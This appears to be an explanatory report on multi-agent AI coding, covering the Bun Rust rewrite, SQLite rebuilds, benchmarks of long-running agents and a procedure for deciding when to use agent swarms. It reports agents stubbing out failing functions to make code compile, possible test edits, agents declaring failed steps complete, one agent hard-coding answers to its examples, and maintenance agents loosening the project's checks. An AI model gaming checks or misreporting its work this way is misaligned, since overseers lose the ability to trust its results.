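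Though he doesn't say so, his argument also suggests that a team doesn't need a perfect specification at the start if a build costs $1,339. It can build the program, see what is wrong, correct the specification and build again. Ten attempts would cost about $13,400, which is less than many companies pay an engineer for two months.

*Cursor Rewrites SQLite* counters that the main difficulty for most product teams is finding out what to build. Requirements change as users respond, and the product has to work with older systems that nobody fully understands. A swarm given a mistaken idea at that stage would write a large amount of code implementing it.

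SQLite's history supports this. Its developers have been releasing it since 2000, and the manual records decisions they made while building the program and watching people use it. Cursor's agents started after the developers had learned all this. The manual is also long, at about 417,500 words assuming 500 words a page, the earlier guess. The smallest engine would have about 46,000 words at ten words a line. Even if Lin's line count leaves out part of the program, a company without such a manual might spend far more on writing one than on the code. Someone writing 2,000 words a day would need over 200 working days to finish it.

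Faster rebuilding is only a partial answer, because it doesn't shorten the time needed to see how customers use each version. If a team spends two weeks building a version and two weeks watching customers use it, cutting the build to one day shortens the cycle from four weeks to a little over two.

Lin himself expects "the right description of intent" to be the scarce thing in software engineering, so the two sides disagree less than it first appears. Whether a swarm suits a particular project depends on whether that description exists before anyone builds the program. It usually exists for a rewrite, a port or an implementation of a standard, but usually not for a new product.

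### Bun: an existing program as the specification

The rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, is the best-documented large build of the first kind. Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes it in detail in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. He has a stake in the result because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes the model he used.

Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, and it kept having memory errors that Rust's compiler would reject. Sumner wanted a close translation with the same structure, so the old code served as the specification. Bun's tests, which were in TypeScript, could run against either version and served to grade the translation.

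He spent about three hours working out with the model how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and had it write the rules in a guide. Other agents determined how long each piece of memory had to last. He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files before starting the rest. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two reviewed it and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the change and were told to assume it was wrong.

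At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once, and they ran into some of the same trouble Cursor's agents had. Two minutes into the full run, agents were undoing one another's work with Git commands, so Sumner banned every Git command except committing a specific file. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced failing functions with empty stubs. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

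The first list of tasks was the compiler's roughly 16,000 errors, and the next was the failing tests. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. On 14 May, 11 days after the start, all the tests passed on every platform and Sumner merged the new code. On one Linux system, the suite made almost 1.4 million individual checks.

His figure of about $165,000 agrees with his token counts. At Fable 5's list prices, 5.9 billion new input tokens cost $59,000, 72 billion cached input tokens cost $72,000, and 690 million output tokens cost $34,500. The total covers only the work up to the merge. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

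Bun's Rust rewrite passed the tests in 11 days, but it wasn't ready to ship. The stable version came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026, *Bun 1.4*). In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen lists missed release dates starting with 7 July. He also found over 5,000 proposed changes waiting on the project's page. The team added many features in those weeks, so the rewrite doesn't account for all the delay.

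By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced, and his team had fixed them all. In one, the Zig code did necessary work inside an assertion, a check that a condition holds. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes from release builds, so those builds skipped the work. The two lines looked almost the same, and the fault didn't appear in debug builds.

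Zig's creator objects that the tests had missed many bugs in the old code, so they couldn't be relied on to check a million lines of new code (Kelley, 2026, *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*). He had fallen out with Bun's team, but the 19 faults support his point about the tests. But agents also reviewed the code before it was merged, and Sumner read much of it beside the original. He also says the Rust version fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version. Critics quoted in Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* claimed that someone had altered tests so that the new version would pass. Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted any, which leaves open whether anyone edited them.

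Outsiders have confirmed that the result works in practice. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which had moved to the new version of Bun in June. Prisma, a database company, ran a script that made the old version use more and more memory until the system killed it. The Rust version stayed at about 118 megabytes through 4,096 repetitions. The October release fixed another 166 issues (Sumner, 2026, *Bun v1.4.3*).

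In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely thinks others can repeat the rewrite if they have a very strong test suite, are willing to spend, and have a motivated engineer who knows the code well. Bun had such an engineer in Sumner, who wrote its first version himself and spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and correcting their instructions.

### When agents have to keep building

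Unlike a rewrite, which has a fixed target, most software keeps changing after its first version. Multi-step SWE, from November 2026, measures how well single agents handle such changes. It has 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps, for 574 steps in all. The agent has two to four hours for each step and starts from the code it left after the previous one. One task follows 15 releases of turso, the SQLite-compatible engine that began as Limbo. The agent first builds the storage layer and later adds indexes on top of it, and hidden tests compare the engine's answers with SQLite's.

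An agent solves a task only if it passes every check in every step. Zeng and colleagues ran nine models four times on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.8% of the steps but solving the whole task in only 18.5% of its attempts. The models left 38 of the 69 tasks unsolved.

| Kind of work | Tasks | Attempts solved, all models | Attempts solved, best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a library faster | 18 | 15.0% | 45.8% |
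| Moving old code to newer tools | 13 | 13.9% | 19.2% |
| Adding the features of later releases | 18 | 5.1% | 12.5% |
| Following new versions of a standard | 20 | 2.9% | 8.8% |

Agents did worst when a new version changed rules that their code already followed. They passed 70.2% of steps that came after a pass, but 14.1% of steps that came after a failure. Bad code may have made the next step harder, or some tasks may be hard throughout. Zeng and colleagues plan to separate these two explanations by starting agents from correct code.

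Few of the failures were due to lack of time, since only 12% of failed steps came close to the time limit. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the step complete and mentioned no problem, and in another 26% it named a problem but stopped anyway. Successful agents differed mainly in checking their work against something independent. One agent working on web page layout passed all the public tests but got floating elements wrong. The public tests had two cases for those elements, compared with 22 in the hidden tests.

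Cursor's reviewers and planners might catch some of this, but nobody has published a swarm's results on these tasks. Grok 4.7 succeeded in only 1.4% of its attempts, although the older Grok 4.5 reached 100% on SQLite in Cursor's swarm. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Cursor let its runs continue until they passed and never changed the specification. Testing the new swarm on the 15 turso releases would show whether it can also maintain a database.

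### When the customer supplies only a description and two examples

Many real requests come with much less than a manual. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 25 tasks that involved building, extending or improving other AI agents, for jobs such as translating scientific PDFs. In the 20 tasks that involved building or extending, the coding agent received written requirements and two example cases. The researchers then tested its work on six hidden cases that covered more of the requirements.

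The best average was 19.1 out of 100 for new agents and 31.6 for extensions. Eleven of the new agents scored at least 90 on the examples by the end of development but averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One contained stored answers to its two examples. Of the hidden test runs that the researchers traced, 58% failed basic checks, mostly because the program stopped with an error or ran out of time.

On PDF translation, providing two examples instead of none raised the average from 0 to 34.3, but four did no better than two. A company can't make up for a missing grade by adding a couple of examples.

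The scores probably understate what agents could do by December 2026, because the newest OpenAI model in the main comparison was GPT-5.6 Sol. The commissions were also harder to grade than a database, because each delivered agent relied on a language model whose output varies, and another model judged most of the results. Three builds of one commission by the same model scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. Even so, GPT-5.5 averaged 5.8 at building new agents but reached 100% on SQLite, where it had a far more detailed specification and Cursor's harness.

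### Smaller arrangements, and what Cursor offers

A program that already works may need steady, small repairs more than a big build. Jiang and Lysenko (2026), in *Instant Software Factories*, describe about 30 agents that maintain a security tool at their company, Socket. Each agent starts on a schedule, reads the project's GitHub page, does one limited task and exits. Some look for bugs, some fix them and others review the fixes. They have no planner and coordinate only through what they leave on GitHub.

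Accepted changes rose from 2.2 a day to about 35 after the agents started. On one sampled day, each accepted change cost $17, not counting the computers that ran the tests. But the agents filed 95% of the 704 new bug reports and other issues, so the increase partly reflects work they found for themselves. At least 25 of their 450 fixes (5.6%) were wrong, and seven of those reached users without being corrected. Seven other changes loosened the project's automatic checks.

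A second person approved nearly every change before it was merged. One reviewer approved 502 changes without asking for a single correction, which casts doubt on the value of that approval. Jiang and Lysenko have written a prompt that sets up a similar arrangement for a new project, but they haven't evaluated it. They recommend the arrangement for tasks that fit into one change and can wait an hour, and think closely connected work may need planners.

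Lin says Cursor has used its swarm for similar maintenance, including raising test coverage on its own code and fixing vulnerabilities in open-source software. Cursor 3 gives customers a related feature, the ability to run many agents in parallel, according to The Decoder. Parallel agents alone don't make a swarm like Lin's, and his report doesn't link to the harness or the version control system, so a company repeating the experiment from that report would have to build both.

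### A decision procedure and two examples

These steps put the cheap checks first:

1. Choose 20 situations the program must handle. Two people write down the correct result for each without talking to each other. If they disagree on more than two, and no existing program or standard can settle it, work on the specification with one or a few agents.
2. Find a way to grade the result that the agents can neither see nor change. If there isn't one, keep the project small enough for a person to check everything.
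3. Give a single agent a typical piece and a fixed budget. If it could finish the whole job in an acceptable time, stop there. Lyu and colleagues' single agents did as well as teams at equal cost.
4. List the other pieces and the decisions they share. Use a swarm only if many of the pieces can go ahead at the same time once someone has made those decisions.
5. Add the cost of checking everything the grade leaves out, and name an expert who will follow the run. Go ahead if the total is still worth paying.

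For example, an insurer might want to replace a 15-year-old program that calculates premiums for its 300 products. It has records of two million quotes and keeps half of them for grading. The two people disagree on five of the 20 situations, mostly about rounding, but the old program's output settles all five. A single agent needs six hours for one product, so all 300 would take it 75 days of continuous work. The products are largely separate once a planner has fixed the rules for rounding, dates and tax. A swarm makes sense here, but the insurer still has to test speed, access rights and combinations that no customer has ever asked for, and decide which of the old program's mistakes to keep.

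Suppose a chain of veterinary clinics wants an app that tells pet owners whether they need an appointment. Two vets disagree on nine of the 20 situations, including whether to see a cat that hasn't eaten for a day. No existing program or standard can settle the disagreement, so the project stops at the first step. It would be better for one agent to build a rough version with a vet and for a single clinic to try it, with vets recording what they would have advised in each case. After a few months, those records might be good enough to write a specification from, with some held back for grading. By then a single agent could probably finish the app.
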